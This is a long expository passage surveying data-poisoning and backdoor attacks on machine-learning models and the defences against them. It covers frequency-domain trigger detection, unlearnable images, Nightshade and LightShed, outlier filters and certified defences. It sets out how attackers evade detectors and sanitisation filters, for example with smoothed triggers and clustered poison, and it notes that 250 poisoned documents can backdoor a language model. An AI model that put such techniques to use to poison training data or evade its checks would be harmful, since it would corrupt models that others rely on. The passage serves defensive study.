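Geiping and colleagues tried to neutralise the attack with differentially private training, which limits the gradients and adds noise to them so that no small group of samples has much influence. Pushing the attack's success rate below 15% reduced accuracy on clean images by more than 20 percentage points.

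### Traces in the frequencies

Some changes that a network can exploit are unusual in a way that is easy to measure. An attacker could raise every pixel value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255, or raise and lower neighbouring pixels by 8/255 in a checkerboard pattern. Both changes alter the same number of values, and they have the same Euclidean length and the same largest change to any value. The uniform change produces what looks like an ordinary, slightly brighter photograph, but the checkerboard adds a fine, regular texture that photographs almost never have.

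Zeng, Park and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers*, built a detector on this difference. They used the discrete cosine transform, which writes an image as a sum of wave patterns from broad (low frequency) to fine (high frequency). Most of a photograph's content is in the low frequencies, because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values. The transform of a sum is the sum of the transforms, so an added trigger adds its own frequencies to those of the image. With suitable scaling, the transform also preserves Euclidean length, so bounding the length of the change limits its total over all frequencies. The attacker can still put the whole change in the high frequencies, where photographs have the least content.

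The detector is a neural network that sees only the frequencies. Zeng and colleagues trained it on clean images and on copies that they had altered with random blocks, noise, shadows or faint blends of other images. They did not include any of the triggers that they later used for testing. For comparison, they trained detectors on the pixels themselves. These are some of the detection rates on CIFAR-10:

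| Trigger | Frequency detector | Pixel detector |
|---|---|---|
| White square | 90.5% | 1.4% |
| Faint blend with a cartoon image | 96.3% | 30.9% |
| Pattern with a limited Euclidean norm | 99.99% | 56.5% |
| Pattern with a limited number of altered pixels | 100% | 0% |

Of the four triggers, the two with limited norms were the easiest for the frequency detector to find, and the plainly visible white square was the hardest. The average detection rate over 20 tests on three datasets was 98.5%.

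Zeng and colleagues do not report false-alarm rates, which can be calculated from their accuracy and detection rates. Half of each test set was poisoned, so accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of clean images that the detector passes. For the trigger with a limited Euclidean norm on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 98.85% and the detection rate was 99.99%, so the detector passed 2 × 98.85 − 99.99 = 97.7% of clean images and wrongly flagged 2.3%. The pixel detector's false-alarm rate was slightly lower, at about 1.8%, so a much stricter threshold does not explain its low detection rates.

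A false-alarm rate of 2.3% can be minor or serious, depending on what the defender does with the flagged images. If an attacker has altered 500 of 50,000 images, the detector will flag nearly all of them and about 1,140 clean ones. Discarding everything flagged loses very little data, but a defender who assumes that every flagged image has been tampered with will be wrong more than twice as often as right.

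The detector was less reliable on other kinds of image. The table shows its results on a set of German traffic signs for the same Euclidean-limited trigger, with false-alarm rates calculated the same way.

| Images used to train the detector | Poison detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 100% | 12% |
| CIFAR-10 | 99.95% | 63% |
| CIFAR-10, then 100 clean traffic signs and 100 altered copies | 99.97% | 17% |

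A detector that flags 63% of clean images is of little use, however much of the poison it finds. Adjusting it with a small amount of clean data from the right source largely solved this false-positive problem, but also cut the detection rate for the blended trigger from 96% to 46%.

Attackers can adapt to this detector as well. Zeng and colleagues designed a smooth trigger by filtering out high frequencies at each step of the search for an effective pattern. With 10% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, it succeeded 97.25% of the time and reduced clean accuracy by only about one percentage point. Triggers made by smoothing an ordinary pattern afterwards succeeded only 75.5% of the time on average, and clean accuracy fell to 76.3%, which would itself give a defender reason to investigate.

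The researchers then retrained the detector on images that contained their smooth trigger. Its accuracy on that trigger was 82.5%, and it found 89.4% of images with other, unseen smoothed triggers. Retraining on simpler smoothed patterns had not transferred to other triggers, because the detector learned to recognise only the pattern in its training data. A defender can therefore restore much of the detector's performance, but needs good examples of the new kind of trigger.

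### Shortcuts in unlearnable images

The changes made by Huang and colleagues also have a pattern. In one version of their method, every image in a class receives the same change, so Δ has only ten different rows, one for each CIFAR-10 class. They acknowledge that this version may be easier to expose, and a rough calculation supports them. If a pixel's value has a standard deviation of 0.25 across images, its average over the 5,000 images in a class has a standard error of about 0.0035. A shared change of 8/255, or about 0.031, moves that average by almost nine standard errors. A defender who knew the clean averages would notice the shift at once, even though no single image looks odd.

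When each image gets its own change, the average may not shift. But Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, found that the changes produced by advanced attacks of this type are linearly separable. A linear classifier given only the changes could identify each image's class. Yu and colleagues then generated artificial changes with this property and found that these were enough for a successful attack. A network trained on such images learns the pattern as a shortcut instead of learning to recognize the objects, even when the pattern is too faint to see.

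A defender can't check for linear separability because that requires the changes on their own, and the defender has only the altered images. A simpler test is to train a model on the dataset and measure its accuracy on a few trusted photographs. A ResNet-18 trained on clean CIFAR-10 data would classify about 19 out of 20 new images correctly, while one trained on a fully altered set would get about 4 right. A drop this large shows that something is wrong with the dataset, but not which images are responsible.

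The test works poorly when the attack barely lowers accuracy. If 80% of the images are altered and 20% are clean, accuracy is still about 87%. Training on only the clean images gives 84%, so the altered images don't reduce accuracy and the defender sees no sudden drop. Altering only some of the images may still be enough for someone who only wants to keep their own photographs out of a model. Huang and colleagues altered the pictures of 50 people in a face dataset with more than 10,000 others, and the trained model recognised those 50 people only 16% of the time, compared with 86% for everyone else.

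Defenders can also weaken the effect of these changes without finding them. Huang and colleagues report that the best ordinary form of data augmentation, a category that includes random distortions of the training images, raised accuracy on the fully altered CIFAR-10 set to 58.5%. Adversarial training, which trains a network on images altered to cause as many errors as possible within a set limit, raised it to about 79%. This training makes the network respond less to small changes, which reduces the amplification in the earlier inequality that the attack relies on.

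### Pixel norms and human perception

Pixel norms measure perception badly, so a limit of 8/255 does not by itself show that people cannot see a change. *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) examines whether the difference between two images must have a small norm for them to look alike, and whether a small norm is enough. The paper is about images that fool a trained classifier, not poisoned training data, but the same question applies to both.

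An image can look almost the same after a change with a large norm. Sharif and colleagues give examples of CIFAR-10 images that other researchers had shifted and rotated slightly. A person sees the same dog or horse in nearly the same place, but almost every pixel now shows a different part of the picture. The Euclidean distance between the original and altered images was at least 15.8, about nine times the most that a limit of 8/255 per pixel value allows, and at least one pixel value changed by 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1.

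To test whether a small norm is sufficient, researchers recruited 399 people online and asked them to name the object or digit in small images. Some participants saw the original images, some saw versions altered to fool a network, and some saw versions altered to mislead people too. Nobody saw an altered image beside its original. In the experiment on handwritten digits, the researchers changed about 4% of the pixels (roughly 31 of 784), which is similar to earlier attacks. People who saw the digits altered to mislead people named the right one 3% of the time.

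Sharif and colleagues caution that earlier attacks may still be well hidden for reasons other than their norm, but the norm alone cannot guarantee it. The experiment also measured whether people recognised the digit, and a person can fail to recognise a digit without suspecting tampering. Failed recognition would still be a problem for a clean-label attack, because if a few altered pixels make a 4 look like a 9, a curator will think the label is wrong and may remove the sample.

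The same weakness appears in handwritten digits without any attacker. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) gives an example of two images of different digits that are only 3.2 apart in Euclidean distance. Changing every pixel in one of them by 0.2 in a random direction would produce a copy 5.6 away from the original, but the digit would still be perfectly legible. The noisy copy would therefore be farther from the original than the image of a different digit is.

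Limiting the largest change to any pixel avoids this error, because two different digits nearly always have some pixels that are black in one and white in the other. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) still calls the largest-change norm a reasonable but arbitrary choice, since what people notice also depends on how many pixels change.

Perceptual distances are designed to follow human judgement more closely. Structural similarity (SSIM) compares the brightness, contrast and local patterns of two images and gives a score from −1 to 1, with higher scores for more similar images. Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) passes both images through a neural network and compares their internal representations, using weights fitted to people's judgements of which images look alike.

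### LightShed and Nightshade

*Nightshade*, a tool artists can use to protect their work, limits a perceptual distance of this kind. It comes from the team behind Glaze, an earlier tool that hides an artist's style and, according to *Copyright Protection in Generative AI* (2024), uses LPIPS to keep its changes imperceptible. Nightshade is more aggressive and poisons text-to-image models. *GLEAN* (2024) explains that a Nightshade image appears to match its caption, but in the model's internal representation it lies far from what the caption describes. The image is therefore close to the original in a representation fitted to human judgement but far from it in the one the attack targets.

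*Nightshade* (2023) reports that a small number of such images is enough to disrupt what a model learns about a particular word. That matters because whoever trains the model may collect only a fraction of the images that artists have altered.

*LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) presents a method to detect and remove these changes. Anyone can run Nightshade on their own pictures, so LightShed can easily be given examples from which to learn what the changes look like. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) describes the steps. LightShed converts an image into a representation that suppresses the subject of the picture and emphasises any regular pattern of alteration. It uses this representation to estimate the change, calculates a detection score from the estimate, and then subtracts the estimate from the image to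 recover something close to the original.

The University of Cambridge reports that LightShed detected images protected by Nightshade with 99.98% accuracy and effectively removed the protection. To do this, LightShed estimates the relevant row of Δ without access to the clean image. This is possible because one program made all the changes and they have a recognisable structure. A limit on perceptual distance makes that structure hard for a person to see but doesn't make it less regular.

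The accuracy figure alone does not show how many ordinary pictures LightShed would flag by mistake. That number matters for collections taken from the web, where protected images are probably rare. However, LightShed cleans images instead of discarding them, and subtracting a very faint estimate from an untouched picture might do little harm.

An attacker planting a backdoor fails if the defender throws the poisoned images away, but the same response would give these artists much of what they want. *Nightshade* points out that if companies could find protected images efficiently and left them out of their training data, the tool would act as a "do-not-train" filter. An artist fails only if the defender removes the poison and trains on the picture anyway.

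## Distance limits used by defenders

Defenders can also set a distance limit by discarding every sample too far from the clean data. Only poisoned samples within the limit then reach training, which can make it possible to prove a maximum for the damage they do. Other methods prove a maximum without a filter, by assuming a limit on the size of the attack.

### Sphere and slab filters

Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, analyse two filters for data with two classes. Let μ_y be the centre of the class with label y, and μ_−y the centre of the other class. The sphere filter keeps a sample x with label y if

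‖x − μ_y‖₂ ≤ r_y.

The slab filter considers only the line between the two class centres. It keeps the sample if

|(x − μ_y)·(μ_y − μ_−y)| ≤ s_y.

The sphere filter keeps points inside a ball around each class centre, and the slab filter keeps points between two parallel planes. The defender chooses the limits r_y for the sphere and s_y for the slab, for example so that the filters remove 30% of the data. Unlike the radius r, r_y does not depend on a clean counterpart, so a filter can also apply it to injected samples.

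In high dimensions, a sphere filter can miss a large shift. Suppose clean samples have 3,072 independent features, each with a variance of 1. Their squared distance from the centre averages 3,072, so a typical distance is √3,072, or 55.43, with a spread of about 0.7. If the attacker shifts a sample by 5 in one direction, the typical squared distance rises by 25 and the typical distance rises to 55.65, an increase of 0.22, which is less than a third of the spread.

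| Filter, set to discard 5% of clean samples | Shifted samples discarded |
|---|---|
| Sphere | about 9% |
| Test along the direction of the shift | about 99.9% |

The slab filter works like the test in the second row only if the shift lies along the line between the class centres. A shift at right angles to that line leaves the slab score unchanged.

The sphere also allows much larger deviations. Its radius must be about 56.6 to accept 95% of the clean samples, because small variations in 3,072 features add up to a long distance. An attacker who builds a sample from scratch can use nearly all of that distance in a single direction, along which clean samples seldom go beyond 3.

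### From an accepted region to a limit on damage

Steinhardt and colleagues turn the accepted region into a limit on the model's loss, a number that measures how badly its outputs fit the labels. Their attacker knows the clean data and the defence, and adds a fraction p of poisoned samples to n clean ones. The argument runs as follows:

1. If the dataset is large and the training suitably regularised, the model's loss on new data is close to its average loss on the clean training samples.

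2. Losses are never negative, so including the poisoned samples can only increase the total. The average clean loss is therefore at most the total loss on all the training samples, divided by n.

3. Training picks the model with the smallest total loss, so this total is no larger than it would be for any other model θ. Under θ, each poisoned sample that passes the filter adds at most the largest loss that any accepted sample could have.

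Therefore, approximately,

loss on new data ≤ (average clean loss of θ) + p × (largest loss of any accepted sample under θ).

This holds for every θ, so the defender can search for the θ that gives the lowest limit. The argument also assumes that the filter keeps the clean samples that matter for the model.

Linear classifiers with labels of 1 and −1 commonly use the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y·θ·x), which is zero when a sample lies far enough on the correct side of the boundary. Within a sphere of center μ_y and radius r_y, the largest hinge loss is 1 − y·θ·μ_y + r_y‖θ‖, or zero if that is negative. The radius therefore appears directly in the limit, multiplied by the fraction of poison.

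Two classes again have 3,072 features and are centred 3 units either side of the origin, and the attacker adds 3% poison. With a sphere of radius 56.6, the lowest limit for any θ is about 0.69. This guarantees little, since a classifier that ignores its input has a loss of 1. Adding a slab that keeps samples within 2 units of their centre along the line between the classes means that every accepted sample is at least 1 unit on the correct side of the boundary. If θ has length one and points along that line, no accepted sample has any loss, and the limit falls to the clean loss of about 0.0085. A misclassified sample has a hinge loss of at least 1, so the error rate is at most about 0.85%.

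Steinhardt and colleagues compute the limit with an algorithm that repeatedly finds the accepted sample with the largest loss and adjusts the model to fit it better. Together, these samples form an attack. If the loss from that attack is close to the limit, the defender knows the limit is not overly pessimistic.

They tested support vector machines (linear classifiers trained with the hinge loss) on handwritten 1s and 7s, photographs of dogs and fish, and IMDB film reviews.

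| Data | Class centres used by the filters | Poison added | Error under the attacks tried | Approximate certified limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 1 and 7 | True | 30% | at most 4% | 7% |
| Dogs and fish | True | 30% | at most 4% | 10% |
| IMDB reviews | True | 3% | 23%, up from 12% | |
| Digits 1 and 7 | Estimated from poisoned data | 30% | 40% | |

The digit classes are well separated, so a poisoned sample that the filters accept can do little harm. The IMDB classes are close together and have many irrelevant features, which lets an attacker do more harm with accepted samples. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (2020) calls both filters not viable because they failed on IMDB. That seems too sweeping, because the same filters gave strong protection on the two image datasets when their centres were correct.

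The last row of the table shows how much the filters depend on their centres. Suppose a class has 1,000 clean samples centred at zero, and the filter accepts anything within 4 units of the class average. If an attacker adds 300 samples at a single point 5 units from zero, the average moves 1.15 units towards them. They are then 3.85 units from the average, so the filter keeps them all. With at most 5% poison, Steinhardt and colleagues could still certify the two image datasets when the filters estimated their centres from the poisoned data.

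A defender with some trusted data can avoid this problem. *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (2019) fits both filters to a clean initial dataset, so the attacker may know the thresholds but cannot change them. It also gives conditions under which the accepted region prevents an attacker from steering a model to chosen parameters, however many poisoned samples they send.

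### Why damaging samples become outliers

An attacker who wants each sample to do the most damage has a reason to place it far from the clean data. Paudice and colleagues explain that under a linear classifier, the loss of a poisoned sample can grow without limit as the sample moves further onto the wrong side of the boundary. Because training minimizes the total loss, this gives the sample more influence on the model.

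One example has two classes centred at (−1.5, 0) and (1.5, 0), with a variance of 0.6 in each direction. Both features must lie between −4 and 4. A single poisoned sample did more harm the farther it was from the clean data, so the attack placed it on the edge of the permitted square. Every point on that edge is at least 2.5 units, or more than three standard deviations, from both class centres.

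The filters were trained on trusted samples. One filter measures each new sample's distance to its fifth-nearest trusted neighbour in the same class and discards the sample if that distance is unusually large. The table gives the error rates for spam emails, with a threshold that 99% of trusted samples pass, and for handwritten 1s and 7s, with a threshold that 90% pass.

| Poison added | Spam, no filter | Spam, filter | Digits, no filter | Digits, filter |
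|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 11.2% | 11.4% | 3.7% | 4.4% |
| 5% | 16.0% | 11.4% | 8.7% | 6.6% |
| 10% | 17.4% | 11.4% | 21.0% | 7.4% |
| 20% | 19.5% | 11.4% | 39.1% | 7.9% |

The error on the filtered spam data is the same in every row, which suggests that the filter removed essentially all the poison. On the digit data, the filtered error still rises, so some poisoned digits probably passed, but the filter prevented most of the damage. It raised the error on clean digits by 0.7 percentage points.

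### Local intrinsic dimensionality

A shift can also change how a sample's neighbours are arranged. Local intrinsic dimensionality measures how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. On a flat sheet, doubling the distance gives four times as many neighbours, or 2², so the dimensionality is 2. In a solid volume it gives eight times as many, or 2³. In practice, researchers take the k nearest neighbours, where k is a number they choose, and estimate the dimensionality as

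−1 / [average of ln(rᵢ/r_max)],

where rᵢ is the distance to the i-th neighbour and r_max is the distance to the furthest of the k.

Suppose a sample has three neighbours, at distances of 1, 1.5 and 2. The estimate is 3.1. If an attacker moves the sample 5 units at right angles to the directions of all three neighbours, the distances become 5.10, 5.22 and 5.39, and the estimate rises to 35 because the distances are now nearly equal. Moving the sample 0.5 units in the same direction raises the estimate only to 3.4. Three neighbours are too few for a reliable estimate, but the example shows why a sample moved away from the clean data tends to get a high score.

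*Local Intrinsic Dimensionality Signals Adversarial Perturbations* (2021) derives bounds on this score. Let s be the length of the shift, y the distance from the shifted sample to a clean reference sample, and F(t) the share of samples within distance t of the shifted one. If y is greater than s and the dataset is large enough, then

ln(F(y)/F(s)) / ln(y/s + η) ≤ dimensionality ≤ ln(F(y)/F(s)) / ln(y/s − η),

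where η is a small allowance for error. If 1% of samples lie within 5 units and 10% within 5.5, for example, both bounds are close to ln 10 / ln 1.1, or about 24.

The paper treats these bounds as theoretical support for linking larger shifts to higher scores. The bounds do not prove that the score must rise, because a larger s changes both logarithms. If samples fill the space evenly, the ratio equals the dimension of the space regardless of the shift. The paper's experiment is better evidence. The researchers shifted 50 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 in the direction that most increased the training error, and found that the estimate and both bounds rose with the size of the shift. On average, only 5.56% of the MNIST shifts and 0.65% of the CIFAR-10 shifts were towards the clean reference sample.

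The largest shifts were 2.5 times the original distance to the reference sample. The bounds became numerically unstable for shifts close to zero. According to the paper, this is unimportant because an attacker needs a fairly large shift to influence a model, but the pixel attacks described earlier are counterexamples. Huang and colleagues' unlearnable images stayed within a cap of 8/255, which would limit the shift of a CIFAR-10 image to about 0.17 times the distance to a reference image 10 units away.

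### Clustered poison

Outlier filters work well against attackers who don't try to evade them. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang designed attacks to pass five filters, which the defender fits to the poisoned dataset.

| Filter | Discards samples that | How the poison passes |
|---|---|---|
| Sphere | lie far from their class centre | The attacker restricts the search to accepted positions |
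| Slab | lie far from their centre along the line between classes | The attacker restricts the search to accepted positions |
| Nearest neighbour | lie far from their fifth-nearest neighbour | Poisoned samples are one another's neighbours |
| Singular value decomposition | lie outside the main directions of variation | A cluster can make its own direction one of the main ones |
| Loss | a model trained on all the data fits badly | The model gains more by fitting a whole cluster than one isolated sample |

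The last three filters can miss poisoned samples that are clustered together. If six poisoned samples are identical, each has five neighbours at a distance of zero, so the nearest-neighbour filter keeps them even if they are far from all the clean data. The row of Δ for an altered sample in such a cluster could have a very large norm.

Clustering the poisoned samples need not weaken the attack. Koh and colleagues proved that if each class's accepted region is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its positions, an attacker can reproduce any attack on a two-class support vector machine or logistic regression model with two distinct poisoned samples, one in each class, repeated as often as necessary. This also makes the attack easier to compute, because the attacker searches for two positions instead of hundreds.

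With 3% poisoned data, the error rose from 3% to 24% on the Enron spam data and from 12% to 29% on the IMDB reviews. The filters had stopped all the earlier attacks the researchers tested. Regularisation did not reliably help either. It limits the influence of each sample, but strong regularisation also makes the model less able to fit a small group of poisoned samples, and Koh and colleagues found that this could make the defender more vulnerable.

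Their attacker knows the clean training data and the defender's training procedure, although strong attacks were still possible without the test data. A search for duplicates would find exact copies, so the attacker may need to spread each cluster out slightly. Clustering also doesn't help against a nearest-neighbour filter like that of Paudice and colleagues, because it measures distance only to trusted samples. But such a filter still accepts points within some region, and the IMDB results with the true class centres show that an accepted region can be large enough for a damaging attack.

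### Bounded attacks and unrestricted replacement

A certificate does not have to rely on a filter. It can start from an assumed limit on the attack and prove what follows for every attack within it. Sosnin and colleagues give the bounded version of such a limit as three numbers:

- n, the most samples the attacker may alter;
- ε, the most that any feature of an altered sample may change;
- ν, the most that its label may change.

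For regression, ν is the largest change to a label's value, and for classification it determines whether the attacker may switch the label. In the notation used so far, n limits the count k, although n also includes samples in which only the label is altered. For samples with d features, ε limits the radius r to √d·ε.

In the replacement version, the attacker may replace up to n samples with any others whose values are in a permitted range, such as 0 to 1 for pixels.

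A defender can use both limits without having the clean dataset. Both are symmetric, so if the poisoning stayed within a limit, the clean dataset is within that limit of the poisoned one. If the defender can prove that training on any dataset within that limit of the poisoned one gives the same prediction, then training on the clean dataset would have given that prediction too.

### Exact certificates for small linear models

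Sosnin and colleagues write the attack, the training and the final test as one optimisation problem. Each training sample i gets a variable sᵢ that is 1 if the attacker alters it and 0 otherwise, and at most n of these variables can be 1. A feature with clean value x can take any value from x − ε·sᵢ to x + ε·sᵢ, so it can change only if sᵢ is 1. Further equations describe every step of training, including the model's output, its loss, the gradient and the updated parameters. The objective is the harm caused, such as the number of test errors the trained model makes.

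A solver then computes lower and upper bounds on the worst-case harm. Any poisoned dataset it finds is a real attack, so the worst case is at least that bad. It also computes an upper limit on the harm from any permitted attack, which is a valid certificate even if the solver stops early. If this limit equals the harm from the worst attack found, the worst case is known exactly.

The researchers tested only models with a single linear layer, and gave the solver one hour and eight processor threads for each problem.

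| Data | Training samples | Attack | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfmoons, two synthetic curved classes | 100 | Label flips | Exact worst case for up to 5 flips |
| Diabetes, a regression problem | 320 | 50 labels changed by up to 0.5 | Optimal attack makes the training loss oscillate |
| Iris, measurements of flowers | 80 | 8 samples replaced | Tighter equations and a faster search for attacks shorten the proof |

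The number of possible attacks explains much of the computing time. There are about 75 million ways to choose 5 labels from 100, and 1.2 billion ways to choose 6. For six or more flips on Halfmoons, the solver still gave valid certificates but could not prove within the hour that they were exact.

The certificates also assume fixed starting parameters and a fixed order of training samples. If the defender retrains with a different random seed, the old certificate doesn't apply. It also doesn't cover inserted or deleted samples, since each poisoned sample must replace an original in the training order.

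### Bounds that follow training step by step

Abstract gradient training, an earlier method by members of the same team, computes bounds instead of searching for an exact answer. After each update, it finds a range that must contain the model's parameters, whatever the attacker does within the limit, and uses that range to bound the next update. The final range bounds the model's predictions. The method scales to larger models and requires no change to the training algorithm, but the ranges can become too wide to be useful.

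A model with one parameter θ shows how this can happen. Suppose training moves θ a tenth of the way towards the average of 100 samples at each step:

θ_new = θ − 0.1 × (θ − average).

An attacker who may move 10 samples by up to 0.1 each can change the average by 0.01 either way, so the possible averages span a range of 0.02. The range of θ cannot end up wider than that, however long training lasts. A crude calculation might treat the two appearances of θ in the formula as independent, so that the first could take its largest value while the second takes its smallest. The calculated range then grows by more than 10% at each step and reaches about 2.3 after 50 steps, more than 100 times the true range.

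Practical methods use more careful calculations, but they still combine possibilities that cannot occur together. In every setting that Sosnin and colleagues tested, existing methods of this kind certified an accuracy of only 0%. The datasets were smaller than those researchers had developed the methods for, and each altered sample in a small dataset has more influence on every update, so this was not a fair test of the methods' usual performance. Still, the comparison shows that a certificate of 0% may reflect loose bounds rather than a model that an attacker could ruin.

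### Adding noise to the training data

A defender can also reduce the effect of small changes by adding random noise to the training data. This approach is called randomised smoothing, and the backdoor defence RAB uses it. The defender trains many models, each on a copy of the data with fresh Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, and takes a majority vote on each prediction. The attacker cannot tailor Δ to the noise because the defender adds it after the attacker has changed the data, so the earlier Gaussian bound applies even if the attacker has seen all the data.

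Suppose a proportion q of models trained on noisy copies would give a certain answer. For training on the clean data instead, the Gaussian distributions have the same spread, but their centres differ by Δ. The proportion giving that answer would be at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) − ‖Δ‖_F/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The answer keeps its majority if this is more than one half, which requires

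‖Δ‖_F < σ·Φ⁻¹(q).

If the attacker alters k samples by at most r each, it is enough that √k·r is below the right-hand side.

The defender has to estimate q by training models. If 100 models all agree, the defender can be 99.9% confident that q is at least 0.933, which certifies a Frobenius norm of up to 1.5σ. If 1,000 models all agree, q is at least 0.993 with the same confidence, and the certified norm is about 2.5σ. Ten times as much training increases the certified norm by about two thirds. The defender can use the same models for every test input.

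The certified changes are small for images. If the noise has standard deviation σ = 0.5, on a scale where full brightness is 1, a unanimous vote of 100 models certifies changes to the training data with a Frobenius norm below 0.75. This covers 100 images that each move a distance of less than 0.075. It does not cover even one CIFAR-10 image in which every value changes by 8/255, because that image moves a distance of 1.74. Covering 250 images with that change would require σ of about 18, which would completely hide the images. Noise on the features also gives no protection against altered labels.

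### Voting among models trained on separate parts

Partition-based voting limits only the number of altered samples. The defender divides the training set into separate parts, trains one model on each, and lets the models vote. If each sample's position in the training set determines its part, altering one sample affects only one model and can change only one vote, no matter how far the sample moves or whether its label changes.

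Switching a vote from the leading answer to the runner-up reduces the lead by 2. The prediction is therefore safe if

2k < votes for the leader − votes for the runner-up.

A defender might divide the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images into 1,000 parts and train a model on each. If a test image gets 600 votes for "dog" and 150 for "cat", the lead is 450, and an attacker who alters 224 or fewer training images cannot change the prediction. If an image's content determines its part, altering the image may move it to another part. The change then affects two models, so the guarantee covers only 112 altered images.

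But each model in this example learns from only 50 images and may be quite inaccurate. Splitting the training data into fewer parts gives each model more data but reduces the largest possible lead. To certify a language model's prediction against the 250 poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues found sufficient for a backdoor, the defender would need a lead of more than 500 votes, and so more than 500 separately trained models.

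### Limits on harm inside and outside the bound

The approaches limit different quantities, so their certified sizes cannot be ranked on one scale. The last two rows of this table use the worked examples above.

| Approach | Quantity limited | Certified size | Model and cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter and loss limit | Poisoned fraction and accepted region | 30% poison, with error at most 7% on digits and 10% on dogs and fish | Linear classifier with true class centres |
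| Exact optimisation | n with ε and ν, or n replacements | 5 label flips in 100 samples | One linear layer, up to an hour |
| Abstract gradient training | n, ε and ν | 0% accuracy certified on the same small problems | Larger networks possible, with bounds at every update |
| Smoothing with noise | Frobenius norm | 1.5σ | 100 models trained on the full dataset |
| Partition-based voting | Count only | 224 of 50,000 samples | 1,000 models trained on 50 samples each |

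A certificate holds inside its bound whether or not anyone detects the attack. In the voting example, an attacker could replace 224 photographs with plain static, which any curator would notice, or alter them invisibly. The certified prediction would be the same in either case, even if nobody looked at the data.

A certificate proves nothing about attacks outside its bound, even if the changes are too small to see. A certificate for five label flips gives no assurance against an attacker who flips six, and neither the voting certificate for 224 samples nor the smoothing certificate in the table covers Huang and colleagues' faint changes to all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. But defenders have to choose the limits without knowing how many samples an attacker can reach or how much the attacker can change them.
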